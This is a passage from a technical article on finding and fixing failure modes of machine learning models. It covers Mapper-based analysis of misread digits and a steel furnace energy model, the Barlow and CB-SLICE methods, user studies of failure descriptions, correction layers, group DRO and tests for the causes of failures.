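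Statisticians call the general remedy selective inference. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes it as making the test account for the fact that the data already suggested the hypothesis. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) conditions the p-value on the clustering, so it measures how often a difference this large would arise among datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In the example with 200 numbers, nearly every such dataset would show a large difference, so the observed one is no longer surprising. The method keeps the false positive rate at the chosen level for clusters from k-means or hierarchical clustering. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) does something similar for differences between whole clusters, without setting aside part of the data.

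These methods test differences in averages, so an engineer cannot simply apply them to the KS statistic and the groups that Mapper produces. But the problem they address affects both of Carlsson and colleagues' studies. The units they tested in the digit study were among the activations that had shaped the graph, and many of the furnace variables had also helped to form the groups, so one would expect the near-zero p-values they report for the furnace. D is still useful for describing how the groups differ. A better way to test whether a feature goes with failure is to describe the feature in words, find new inputs that match the description, and measure how often the model fails on them.

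### The misread fives

In the digit study, Carlsson and colleagues compared three failure modes of misread fives (groups 30, 40 and 47) with a group of correctly read fives (group 50). In all three failure modes, the network gave the digit eight an average probability between 0.5 and 0.9. It also often suggested two or three for images in group 40. Group 30 was the only one of the three in which it still gave five any real probability.

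For each failure mode, the researchers picked the five units with the highest KS values in the last layer before the output. They then made a saliency map for each unit on each image, marking the pixels where a small change would most affect the unit's activation. The units in this network output zero whenever their combined input is negative, and a small change to a pixel usually leaves that output at zero, so the map is blank. A blank map therefore means that the unit contributed nothing to the network's answer for that image.

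The researchers looked at the maps to judge which digit each unit seemed to respond to. The table shows the share of blank maps for the units they could match to a digit. A dash means the unit was not among the top five for that group.

| Unit | Seems to respond to | Group 30 | Group 40 | Group 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 36.1% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| 49 | 5 | – | – | 54.3% |
| 81 | 5 | 60.7% | 91.8% | 84.3% |
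| 89 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 3 | – | 4.1% | – |
| 119 | 8 | – | 17.9% | – |
| 122 | 8 | – | – | 3.6% |
| 124 | 8 | 8.2% | – | – |

The units that seem to respond to fives were inactive on most of the images in groups 40 and 47, while the units for threes and eights were nearly always active. This fits the network's answers, since units 24 and 81 were active more often in group 30, where the network still gave five some probability. Carlsson and colleagues saw the effect of specks that closed loops mainly in the maps of the units for eights, which suggests that closed loops made a five look like an eight.

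This account of the failure is plausible and more specific than "fails on noisy images", but several parts of it rest on judgement. The researchers decided by eye what each unit responds to. For each failure mode, they also chose to print two images with especially clear maps and two with especially unclear ones, so the printed images show the range of the maps but not how often noise closes a loop. The full collection is in their supplementary material. The published shares cover only the failures, so a reader cannot see how often units 24 and 81 are inactive on fives the network gets right, although their high KS values mean that the activations must differ a good deal.

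The comparison group, group 50, may well consist largely of clean fives. The failure modes included most of the noisy images and almost none of the clean ones, so the remaining images include roughly 8,000 clean ones and 3,000 noisy ones. If group 50 is mostly clean, some of the difference between the groups comes from noise in general, including harmless noise. A comparison with noisy fives that the network still read correctly would be more informative. An even better test would be to erase the specks that close the loops, leave the rest of the noise, and see whether the network's answer changes back to five.

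### Barlow: features from a second network

Deciding what a unit responds to is difficult because the features of an ordinary network are often hard to recognise. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, avoid the problem by taking their features from a different network. Their method, Barlow, uses a robust network, which learns from images altered in the most harmful way that a small change allows. Its training minimises the average of

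max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ of loss(x′, y)

where x is the original image, y is its label and ρ limits the size of the change. Earlier research had found that the features of such networks are easier for people to recognise. The network under inspection need not be robust itself, because the borrowed features serve only to describe the images.

Barlow works on one class at a time, in five steps:

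1. Collect all the images that truly belong to the class, to study what the model misses, or all those that the model assigns to it, to study its false alarms.
2. Run them through the robust network and keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the inspected model is wrong.
3. Train a small decision tree to predict the errors. Each branch asks whether one feature is above or below some value, and the tree is at most three questions deep.
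4. Keep the end points of the tree, called leaves, where the error rate is well above that of the class and which hold a fair share of its errors.
5. Show the engineer each feature through the six images where it is strongest, heatmaps of the regions involved, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it.

A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, misclassified 30.9% of purses. One feature looked like a detector for buckles. Among purses where it was weak, the error rate rose to 41.8%, and this group held 64% of all the errors on purses. These numbers imply that the group contained about 47% of the purses and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%, or half as high. The paper reports a smaller difference, 10.9 percentage points, because it compares the group with the whole class. When the network labelled a dog a Rhodesian Ridgeback,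 it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when a feature resembling a collar was weak.

The researchers looked for leaves that had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average and contained more than a fifth of the class's errors. With one question per tree, they found such a leaf for 60% of classes when they grouped images by true label and for 21% when they grouped them by the network's answer. With three questions, they found one for 90% and 65%. They used training images because ImageNet has about 1,300 of these per class and only 50 in its validation set. The network's errors on images it was trained on may differ from its errors on new ones. The researchers also used the same images to choose the questions and to measure the leaves' error rates, which may exaggerate those rates.

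Singla and colleagues state that the analysis shows only correlation. Purses without visible buckles might also be softer, or more often photographed from behind, and the tree cannot show which of these properties causes the errors. The features also come from another network, so a strong link between a feature and the errors does not show that the inspected model represents that feature.

### CB-SLICE: changing a concept inside the model

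In some models, the engineer can change a feature and see the effect. CB-SLICE, the method from Konforti and colleagues, applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the answer from them. The engineer can overwrite a predicted concept and let the rest of the network recompute its answer.

The method takes the validation images that the model got wrong and scores each concept i on each image:

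Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ with ĉᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ with ĉᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the model's probability that the concept is present, ŷ is its original set of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a model gives a bird a 70% chance of being medium-sized and an 80% chance of being a waterbird. If setting "medium size" to absent lowers the chance of a waterbird to 30%, the divergence is about 0.58. If setting it to present raises the chance to 90%, the divergence is about 0.04. The score is 0.3 × 0.58 + 0.7 × 0.04, or about 0.20.

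CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class. It then clusters the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts, using a mixture model that also favors slices whose members share the same true and predicted concepts. To explain a slice, it overwrites the concepts again and picks those that most affect whether an image belongs to the slice. The engineer sees these concepts as keywords, each marked as present or absent and as predicted correctly or not.

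Those marks help separate two kinds of failure. In MNIST-Sum, one of the test datasets, the model has to add two digits from 0 to 3 shown in an image. In one slice, the model got a concept wrong, misreading a 3 on the right as a 2 and so answering 5 instead of 6. In another, the images showed two ones that were not red, and the model recognised every concept correctly but still got the sum wrong. The researchers had coloured 90% of such pairs red, so the second half of the model had seen few pairs that were not red. The first slice is a reason to examine how the model reads digits, and the second is a reason to add examples of the rare combination.

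Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known error slices, and compared it with Domino, HiBug2 and three other methods. The score was again the share of a slice's ten likeliest members that belonged to the matching true slice. These are the results for models that learned concepts and answers together:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land birds and waterbirds) | 0.83 | 0.62 |
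| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the models learned the concepts before the answers, CB-SLICE was still ahead on three datasets and about level with another method on MetaShift.

The tests favour CB-SLICE because every dataset came with labels for the attribute behind the planted failure, such as the background in Waterbirds or the colour red in MNIST-Sum. An engineer facing an unknown failure may not have a label for its cause. Konforti and colleagues say that the method depends on complete and accurate concept labels and requires training a concept bottleneck model. They could judge the slices that matched no planted failure only by looking at examples.

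A high score also shows only that the answer is sensitive to the concept, which can be true even when the model predicted the concept correctly. A more direct check would be to set the concept to its true value and count how many errors disappear.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

All of these methods need a person to interpret the evidence, so how well people do this matters as much as the algorithms. Singla and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe 1,200 of Barlow's features, and on average the workers found more than 800 of them fairly easy to describe. They also had 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft use the method for an hour each. All 14 could describe the features for at least one of the two groups of images they inspected, and ten could do so for both. The other four found features that mixed two things, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how a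 feature's strength showed in the image. One participant noticed that a feature for seat belts looked like "a hair detector".

The practitioners were enthusiastic, but the study did not check whether their explanations were true. It also began with groups whose features crowd workers had already rated as easy to describe. The study is good evidence that people can describe Barlow's features in words, but weak evidence that their descriptions are accurate.

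Johnson and colleagues tested whether people's descriptions of a network's failures were correct. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs. For each of five objects, such as skis or giraffes, they formed slices from the test images that contained it and marked the images in which the network had missed it. Domino produced some of the slices, a similar method called PlaneSpot produced others, and the rest were random selections of errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices and described where the network did badly. The researchers then searched for images that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the network's overall accuracy on that object.

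Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore seems to help, though about a quarter of the descriptions it led to were wrong.

A slice that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct description. The students marked which of the 20 images in each slice fitted their description, and the number that fitted had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). Of the descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot slices, 61% were correct overall, and 60% were correct when at least 15 images fitted. This would be expected if the algorithms pick out the failures from groups that the model mostly handles well, as with the skis on snow. It is also a reason not to judge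 a slice by whether somebody can name what its images share.

People often disagreed as well. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. All three recognised "broccoli on pizza" in one slice, but they gave three different descriptions for 30% of the slices. The study is small, and its participants had general training in machine learning but no experience with this model. Someone who knows the data well might do better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people test a description immediately and look for images that contradict it, but they did not try this.

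Explanations of individual predictions have a similar weakness. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some models to rely on an irrelevant cue (a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background). They then showed 200 people a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew in advance which cues might be a problem.

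There were three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over several noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. Influence functions show the training images that most affected the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, sound model | Warned, flawed model |
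|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who knew about the cues and had TCAV rejected the flawed model. SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have made people who weren't warned somewhat more cautious about it, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. TCAV's advantage also depends on the user knowing which concept to test, because the user has to supply it.

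Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps can also give false positives. When they added the tag to an image, the maps tended to highlight it even for models that did not rely on it. The evidence for closed loops in the misread fives comes from maps of the same general type, so the highlighted specks are a good reason to suspect the loops but do not prove that the specks changed the network's answer.

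*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some of them may be effective after all. But even if an explanation contains signs of a hidden cue, someone has to notice them, and the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study mostly did not.

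## Correcting the outputs or redesigning the model

The misread fives showed how hard it can be to confirm a plausible explanation of a failure mode. Correcting the outputs, unlike redesigning the model, does not depend on such an explanation. Carlsson and colleagues tried correcting the outputs in both of their test cases. It helped a great deal with the digits and very little with the steel furnace.

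### How a correction layer works

Once Mapper has grouped the errors, Carlsson and colleagues build the correction layer in three steps:

1. Train one classifier for each failure mode, to separate the members of that mode from all the other data.
2. Run each classifier on data with known answers and measure the errors on the cases it catches. These are not exactly the members of the mode, since a classifier may also catch similar inputs that belong to other groups.
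3. When a new input arrives, check whether any of the classifiers catches it, and adjust the network's output if one does. If the network chooses between labels, the layer substitutes the correct label of the failure mode. If the network predicts a quantity, the layer subtracts the average error.

Several classifiers may catch the same input, and the method leaves it to the engineer to decide how to combine their corrections.

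The first step is difficult because the classifier has to recognise the failure mode without the network's error. Mapper uses the error as one of its filters when it forms the groups, but the error on a new input is unknown until the true answer is available. If two inputs look alike and the network overestimates one and underestimates the other, Mapper can put them in different groups, but no classifier can determine which group a new input of that kind belongs to.

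### When subtracting the average error helps

Let e be the error on one case, meaning the prediction minus the true value, and let m be the average error that the layer subtracts. Suppose m is above zero, so the network tends to overestimate. After the correction the error is e − m, and the prediction has improved if

|e − m| < |e|

Squaring both sides gives e² − 2em + m² < e², which simplifies to

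e > m/2

A case therefore improves only if its error is more than half the average. Suppose a failure mode has three cases with errors of 2, 10 and 18. The average is 10, so the cut-off is 5. Subtracting the average leaves errors of −8, 0 and 8. The second and third predictions are better, but the first is now off by 8 instead of 2.

All three errors had the same sign, so a shared sign does not guarantee that a correction will improve every prediction. Carlsson and colleagues recommend correcting only modes whose errors are large and consistent in sign, and write that they can then rely on the correction to improve every prediction it changes. That would be true only if every error in the mode were more than half the mode's average error. Grouping by the size of the error makes this more likely, but the classifier will also select cases from outside the group.

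The correction still helps on average. In the example, it reduces the mean squared error from about 142.7 to 42.7. The reduction of 100 is m², the square of the average error, and the same formula applies to any group that the layer corrects by its own average error. If new cases have a different average error, m′, the correction changes their mean squared error by m² − 2mm′, which is a reduction only if m′ is more than m/2. For example, an offset of 10 still helps if the average error on new cases is 6, but does harm if it is 4.

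### The noisy digits

Similarly, replacing a label helps whenever the share of caught images that have the mode's label is higher than the network's accuracy on those images. Suppose the classifier for a mode of misread fives catches 100 images, of which 70 really are fives, and the network had read 20 of the 100 correctly. Changing every answer to five makes 70 of them right, a gain of 50. The digit network was 99.05% accurate on clean images, so the layer could hardly improve accuracy there and mainly had to leave the network's answers unchanged.

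On the first set of noisy images, which went into the Mapper graphs, the network's accuracy was 40.45%. The researchers tested the correction layer on two other sets. One was the fifth of the mixed clean and noisy images that they had left out of each graph. The other was an evaluation set of 10,000 newly made noisy images. The 2018 preprint by Carlsson and colleagues compares three simple kinds of classifier:

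| | Accuracy, mixed images | Accuracy, evaluation set | Clean images among those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 69.40% | 41.14% | – |
| With naive Bayes | 73.33% | 48.34% | 6.85% |
| With logistic regression | 75.45% | 59.57% | 0.21% |
| With a linear support vector machine | 75.83% | 60.47% | 0.32% |

The 2020 paper reports results only for logistic regression, which raised accuracy on the evaluation set by 18.43 percentage points. This corrected a net 1,843 images and cut the network's 5,886 errors by about 31%. The gain is large for such simple classifiers, especially as they barely affected results on clean images, but the corrected system still misclassified about four in ten noisy images.

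The evaluation set is also only partly new. The researchers made it by adding fresh noise, of the same kind and strength, to the same 10,000 digit images they had used to build the failure modes. The classifiers had therefore already been exposed to most of these handwritten digits, with different noise.

The mixed images give some idea of how much this matters, because the noisy digits in the left-out fifth had no other noisy version in the training data. About half of the mixed images were clean and the layer barely changed those, so the overall gain of 6.05 points implies a gain of roughly 12 points on the noisy half, compared with 18.43 on the evaluation set. Part of the difference may have other causes, since the preprint describes training new classifiers for the second test. The 12-point gain is probably the better guide to how the layer would perform on new handwriting, but neither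 set tests a different kind of noise.

Carlsson and colleagues did not compare the correction layer with a network retrained on noisy images. Such a network would have been easy to make, because adding noise to the 60,000 training images requires no new labels, and it might well have done better than 60%. The experiment shows that the correction layer is much better than leaving the network's answers uncorrected, but not whether correction is better than redesign.

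### The steel furnace

An electric arc furnace melts scrap steel one batch (or "heat") at a time. Carlsson and colleagues trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 20 units, to predict how much electricity each heat would use at a stainless steel mill in Avesta, Sweden. The network's 14 inputs were the total weight of material, the weights of seven types of raw material, the amounts of propane and oxygen, the length of the process and the delays. The researchers trained it on 9,533 heats from about two years of production and tested it on the 2,384 heats that followed. Testing on later heats matters because a plant always uses such a model on future heats.

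The researchers trained a classifier for each of the 88 groups that Mapper had found. They allowed a classifier to correct predictions only if it passed two checks. Let G be the average error of the group, and T the average error of all the training heats that the classifier catches. G and T had to have the same sign, and they had to satisfy

|G − T| < |G|

so that subtracting T would bring the group's average error closer to zero. If G is positive, this holds only when T lies between 0 and 2G, so the second check already includes the first. It is also the same as requiring G to be more than T/2, which is the rule for a single case applied to a group's average. It protects the average prediction in the group but not every prediction.

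These are the results on the test heats:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| R² (share of the variation in electricity use that the model explains) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Average error | −70 kWh | −81 kWh |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1,988 kWh | 1,867 kWh |
| Largest underestimate | 13,954 kWh | 12,284 kWh |
| Largest overestimate | 6,520 kWh | 7,123 kWh |

The improvement the paper reports is a drop of 121 kWh per heat in the standard deviation. The average error and the largest overestimate both got slightly worse. The researchers note that 121 kWh is roughly the effect of loading 300 kg less scrap, which could be within the accuracy of the plant's scales, and they judge the improvement to be within the noise of the process.

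This may be a little harsh, because standard deviations do not subtract directly. Reducing the standard deviation from 1,988 to 1,867 kWh is equivalent to removing an independent source of error with a standard deviation of about 680 kWh. But the researchers chose the best of seven classifier settings using results on these same test heats, which would make the gain look larger than it is. Either way, an operator would still get predictions that are typically off by well over 1,000 kWh.

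The small gain is surprising at first, because the groups had large average errors. The four that the researchers chose for inspection were:

| Group | Heats | Average error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1247 | 165 | +2,160 kWh | Overestimate |
| 1250 | 213 | +2,350 kWh | Overestimate |
| 1248 | 202 | −2,740 kWh | Underestimate |
| 1252 | 355 | −2,970 kWh | Underestimate |

The most likely reason is that the classifiers could not reliably tell which group a new heat belonged to. Noise leaves obvious traces in an image and in the network's activations, but two heats with similar recorded ingredients and timings may use quite different amounts of electricity for reasons nobody recorded. The process may also have changed between the training and test periods.

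Correcting the outputs apparently suits some models better than this one. The preprint by Carlsson and colleagues mentions another model, which predicted the temperature in electric arc furnaces and had failure modes in which its predictions were consistently off by nearly 100 °C. According to the preprint, subtracting the average error improved that model significantly, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

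Inspecting the electricity model was more productive. Two of the seven raw material types, labeled C and D in the paper, were among the variables with the highest Kolmogorov–Smirnov values in all four groups. Because the network already received the weights of both materials, the researchers conclude that it misestimates their effect on electricity use. That is reasonable, but heats with a lot of C or D could also differ in some other way that the network's inputs did not capture, such as the shape of the scrap.

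The other finding concerns "effective energy", the plant's own estimate of how much of the energy the process actually uses, which the network did not receive. It was lower than usual in the two groups that the network overestimated, and higher in group 1252, which it underestimated. Effective energy could be added as an input, but the plant's energy variables belong to a system that determines when the steel is ready to pour. If the plant knows the effective energy only near the end of a heat, or calculates it partly from the electricity already used, it would be of little use for prediction.

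The paper offers only guidance and doesn't test either finding in a redesigned network. Computing time is unlikely to have been the obstacle, because the researchers had already trained networks with 240 combinations of settings, ten times each.

### Later models of steel furnaces

The nearest thing to the missing redesign appeared two months later. Carlsson, Samuelsson and Jönsson (2020), in *Modeling the Effect of Scrap on the Electrical Energy Consumption*, tested whether describing the scrap in more detail would improve predictions of electricity use. They trained neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) on data from a different furnace, at a mill in Hofors, Sweden, that makes steel for tubes, rods and ball-bearing rings. They described the scrap in four ways:

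- by its total weight alone
- by 20 variables based on the plant's own scrap codes
- by 12 categories based mainly on shape, such as thin plate, turnings and shredded scrap
- by four categories based on density

With each of four ways of cleaning the data, all three detailed descriptions gave better predictions than total weight alone, and the categories based on shape gave the best. Carlsson and colleagues explain that scrap with a large surface area for its volume heats up faster and so melts sooner, and a shorter melt loses less heat. Density is a poor substitute for shape because thin and thick plates have similar densities but melt at different rates. The plant's codes are too fine because some distinguish between pieces of the same shape that differ only in their alloys.

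This change to the inputs had a stated reason and produced a measured improvement, and it fits the suspicion that the Avesta network misjudged certain materials. But the researchers chose the categories from what metallurgists know about melting, not from failure modes, and the paper does not cite *Fibers of Failure*. They also compared the models by overall accuracy, so the results do not show whether predictions improved for any particular group of badly predicted heats.

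In another example from the same paper, Carlsson and colleagues examined how each input affected one model's predictions. They found that injecting more carbon raised the predicted electricity use, although burning carbon adds heat. The plant's engineers explained that they inject carbon throughout the process, so the amount mostly reflects how long the batch took. The researchers question whether the model should use the variable, but they do not report a model without it.

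Carlsson's doctoral thesis, *Applied Machine Learning in Steel Process Engineering* (2021), returns to the result on scrap shape. Its abstract recommends better data as the main way to improve predictions and does not mention a redesign based on failure modes. In *A Proposed Methodology to Evaluate Machine Learning Models at Near-Upper-Bound Predictive Performance*, Carlsson and Samuelsson (2023) instead ask how much training data a steel model needs, how accurate it can become, and how long it stays accurate. None of this work appears to include a version of the Avesta model rebuilt around types C and D or effective energy.

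### Reweighting groups during training

A correction layer doesn't change the network, but some quantitative corrections retrain it. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, where loss measures how wrong the network is on each example. A group that makes up 5% of the training data therefore has 5% of the weight in that average. The simplest remedy is to count each of its examples more than once. If the street photographs from earlier were training data, with 950 taken by day and 50 by night, counting each night photograph 19 times would give the two groups equal weight.

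Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the connection strengths θ that make the worst group's loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, each group has a weight q_g, and the training repeats two steps. It first raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses:

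new q_g = q_g · exp(ηL_g) / Σₕ qₕ · exp(ηLₕ)

The method then changes the connection strengths slightly to lower the weighted sum of the losses, Σ q_g L_g. η controls how quickly the group weights change. Suppose the day and night photographs start with equal weights, and the loss is 0.1 by day and 1.5 by night. With η set to 1, which is much larger than normal but makes the effect easy to see, the weight of the night photographs rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in one step. If the two losses become equal, the group weights stop changing.

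Group DRO changes the training objective, which is part of the model's design. It is still a quantitative correction, because it computes the change from measured losses without using an explanation of why the network fails at night. Without that explanation, it can make the wrong correction. If the night photographs are too dark to show the parked cars, giving them extra weight cannot help the network detect the cars and may reduce its accuracy in daylight. If many of the night photographs have wrong labels, extra weight pushes the network to learn those labels.

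Group DRO also has two practical problems. First, it requires group labels for the training examples, but engineers usually find failure modes in test data, so someone has to add the labels by hand or train a classifier to recognise the mode, as for a correction layer. Second, a large network may fit the training examples in every group almost perfectly. The losses are then all close to zero and the group weights have little effect, even if the network still fails on new night photographs. Engineers can reduce this second problem by limiting how closely the network fits the training data.

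Whether a change counts as a correction or a redesign depends on how the engineer arrived at it. Suppose a team works out that its X-ray model relies on chest drains, and then gives more weight to patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain. The calculation may be the same as in group DRO, but this is a redesign because the team chose the groups based on its explanation of the cause. A correction layer can also lead to a redesign. If an engineer finds that the layer's adjustment to a furnace model depends almost entirely on one type of scrap, the next step might be to describe that scrap better in the inputs and retrain.

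### Choosing between the two

The choice often depends on access to the model and its training data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may be able to adjust its outputs but not retrain it, and for some models the original training data is no longer available. A correction layer requires only the model's outputs, some information about each input, and enough past cases with known answers. Corrections based on few cases are less reliable. If the errors within a group have a standard deviation of 1,000 kWh, the average error over 15 heats is uncertain by about 260 kWh (one standard error), while the average over 355 heats is uncertain by about 53 kWh. Correcting many small groups separately can therefore add noise to the predictions.

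The more basic requirement is that the failure cases look different from the cases the network gets right. The collapsed-lung detector tended to miss patients without a chest drain, but healthy patients have no drain either. If the detector classifies 1,000 patients without drains as healthy, and 20 of them have a collapsed lung, a layer that reversed all 1,000 predictions would correct 20 and make 980 correct ones wrong. To do better, the layer's classifier would have to find the signs of a collapsed lung that the detector missed, which is the original problem. Retraining the detector to recognize those signs seems a better use of effort.

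A correction layer usually takes little work to build, though it adds computation each time the network runs. If each classifier in the digit study used the same 9,472 activations that shaped the graph, the 41 classifiers would have about 388,000 adjustable numbers. A redesign takes more work at the start. The engineer has to find the cause, which can take many experiments, then retrain the network and retest it on everything, because retraining can change its answers on inputs unrelated to the failure mode. Retraining a network with 20 hidden units is trivial, but for a very large model it may be the largest part of the work.

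The two approaches also differ in how they handle cases nobody has seen yet. The digit layer learned from a single kind of noise, so there is no reason to expect it to help much with blurred or tilted digits. A redesign that removes the cause can help with new forms of the same problem, but it may not. For example, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's extra training on darkened images helped their drone detectors with even darker simulated images, but made almost no difference to one detector on real night photographs.

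Known failure modes also change over time. Carlsson and Samuelsson expect a steel model to become less accurate the longer a plant uses it, because equipment wears out and operators change their procedures. An offset also goes out of date. If a layer subtracts 2,350 kWh from the network's prediction for a certain kind of heat, and a furnace upgrade reduces the network's average error on those heats below 1,175 kWh, the layer starts to increase the mean squared error. Someone has to keep checking the offsets against recent data.

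Correcting the outputs is reasonable when the errors are consistent and easy to recognise, new inputs resemble past ones, and nobody can change the network or knows why it fails. Redesigning the model makes more sense when the failures are serious and likely to recur in new forms, and the engineer suspects a cause that an experiment can test.

A team can also correct the outputs while it looks for the cause, but it has to rebuild or remove the correction layer after the redesign. Retraining changes the activations that the classifiers may rely on, and it should shrink the errors. If retraining cuts the average overestimate from 10 to 4, a layer that still subtracts 10 will leave predictions 6 too low on average.

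## Tracing a failure mode to a part of the design

To redesign a model, an engineer has to work out which design choice causes its failures. They can change part of the design and retrain, but each attempt takes time, and an unsuccessful one reveals little. Quicker tests can usually narrow down the possible causes first. Before running any of them, it is worth calculating how much even a perfect fix would improve the model.

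### What a perfect fix could achieve

Suppose a network gets 10% of its inputs wrong, and one failure mode holds 8% of those errors. On 10,000 test inputs there are 1,000 errors, of which 80 belong to the mode. A fix that removed all 80 and changed nothing else would leave 920, so the overall error rate would fall from 10% to 9.2% at best. In general, if e is the overall error rate and s is the mode's share of the errors, the lowest rate that fixing the mode can reach is

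e(1 − s)

For a mode that accounts for 40% of the errors, the limit is 6%. Fixing only half of that mode would remove 200 errors, more than twice as many as fixing the smaller mode completely. A change can exceed the limit if it also helps on other inputs, but an engineer shouldn't count on that.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If they are not, the engineer can multiply the number of errors in each mode by the harm that each one does. If two modes are equally easy to fix, one with 80 errors should come before one with 400 when each of its errors does more than five times as much harm. That is quite likely when an error can injure someone and nobody later in the process would catch it, as with the untreated patients whom the collapsed-lung detector tended to miss. Such patients are probably also more common among those a hospital would use the detector for than in the test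 set, so the test set may understate how often the failure happens as well as how much harm it does.

The same type of error can also matter more in one application than in another. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a tumour detector with a robot that picks up objects. If the detector finds a tumour but places it slightly wrong, a doctor can correct the outline, but a robot with a slightly wrong position may fail to grip the object.

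### Five candidate causes

| Suspected cause | What the engineer would observe | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | People who look at the inputs agree with the network | Relabel the cases without showing the old labels |
| Missing input information | Nearly identical inputs have different correct answers | Add the missing information for some cases and retrain |
| Too few training cases | The network handles similar training cases but fails on new ones | Retrain with different numbers of similar cases |
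| An architecture that discards information | The network cannot fit the cases even in training, though the input contains the answer | Look for the information in each layer |
| An objective that rewards the wrong thing | Bad outputs get good scores | Score a good and a bad output with the objective |

Labels are the easiest to check because nobody has to train anything. If the new labels mostly match the network's answers, the failure mode is largely an error in the test set, and correcting the labels removes it. If they match the old labels, the engineer still needs to check similar training cases, since the network may have learned the wrong answer from mislabeled ones. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) lists questions that practitioners ask about failures, including whether the answer is really incorrect.

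Missing information can look like a weakness of the network. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) gives an example. A box around a dog's head is correct only if something hides the rest of the dog. A detector that receives only the pixels inside the box can't tell whether the body is hidden, and neither can a person. With inputs that people can't judge by eye, such as the furnace data, an engineer can look for pairs of cases with nearly identical inputs but very different correct answers. If there are many such pairs and their labels are right, the inputs lack something, as the furnace model's inputs may have lacked effective energy.

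To test whether a failure mode comes from having too few training cases, the engineer retrains the network with, say, 100, 200 and 400 cases like the failing ones and keeps everything else the same. If the error rate on such cases falls from 60% to 45% to 34%, more of them will probably help. If it stays near 60%, collecting another 400 of the same kind is unlikely to be worthwhile.

An architecture, or a fixed preprocessing step, can discard information from the input. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues found signs of this in older detectors that described images by the directions of the edges in each small patch. When they turned these descriptions back into pictures, false alarms that were obviously wrong in the original photographs looked like the real object. They concluded that the choice of features caused many of the false alarms. The reconstructions may have lost some detail that the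 detectors still had, but if two images do have the same description, no amount of training data will help a detector tell them apart.

An engineer can test the objective without training anything, by computing it for an output that people would accept and one they would not. Suppose a network has to draw a line one pixel wide, and the objective adds up the squared differences between its pixels and the correct ones. In a row that the line crosses, one pixel should be 1 and the rest should be 0. If the network draws the line one pixel too far to the right, two pixels are wrong and the row scores 2. If it draws nothing, only one pixel is wrong and the row scores 1. So when the network is unsure of the exact position, the objective rewards it for leaving the line out.

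A failure mode can have more than one cause. If most patients with collapsed lungs in the training data have a chest drain, a network can lower its objective by learning to detect drains. An engineer could attribute this failure to the data, which contains too few collapsed-lung patients without drains, or to the objective, which gives those patients too little weight. It is often better to start with whichever is easier to change.

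### Changing one feature, and fitting the failing cases

The most direct way to test whether a feature matters is to change only that feature. For the misread fives, an engineer could erase the specks that close their loops. This test needs a control, because removing any noise might help. If erasing those specks corrected 45 out of 100 misread fives, and erasing the same number of specks elsewhere corrected 10, closed loops would explain about 35 of the failures. Photographs are harder to edit cleanly, since painting out a chest drain may leave a smudge that also affects the network. In a concept bottleneck model, the engineer can avoid this by overwriting a concept, as CB-SLICE does.

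This kind of test can confirm the description of a failure without revealing its cause. A network might misread fives with closed loops because its training images contained no noise, or because one of its layers blurs small gaps.

To choose between those explanations, the engineer can train a copy of the network on the failing cases with correct labels and see whether it can fit them at all. If it can't, more data of the same kind will not help, and the likely causes are contradictory labels, missing information or the architecture. (A badly chosen training setting can also stop a network from fitting its data, so it is worth trying a few.)

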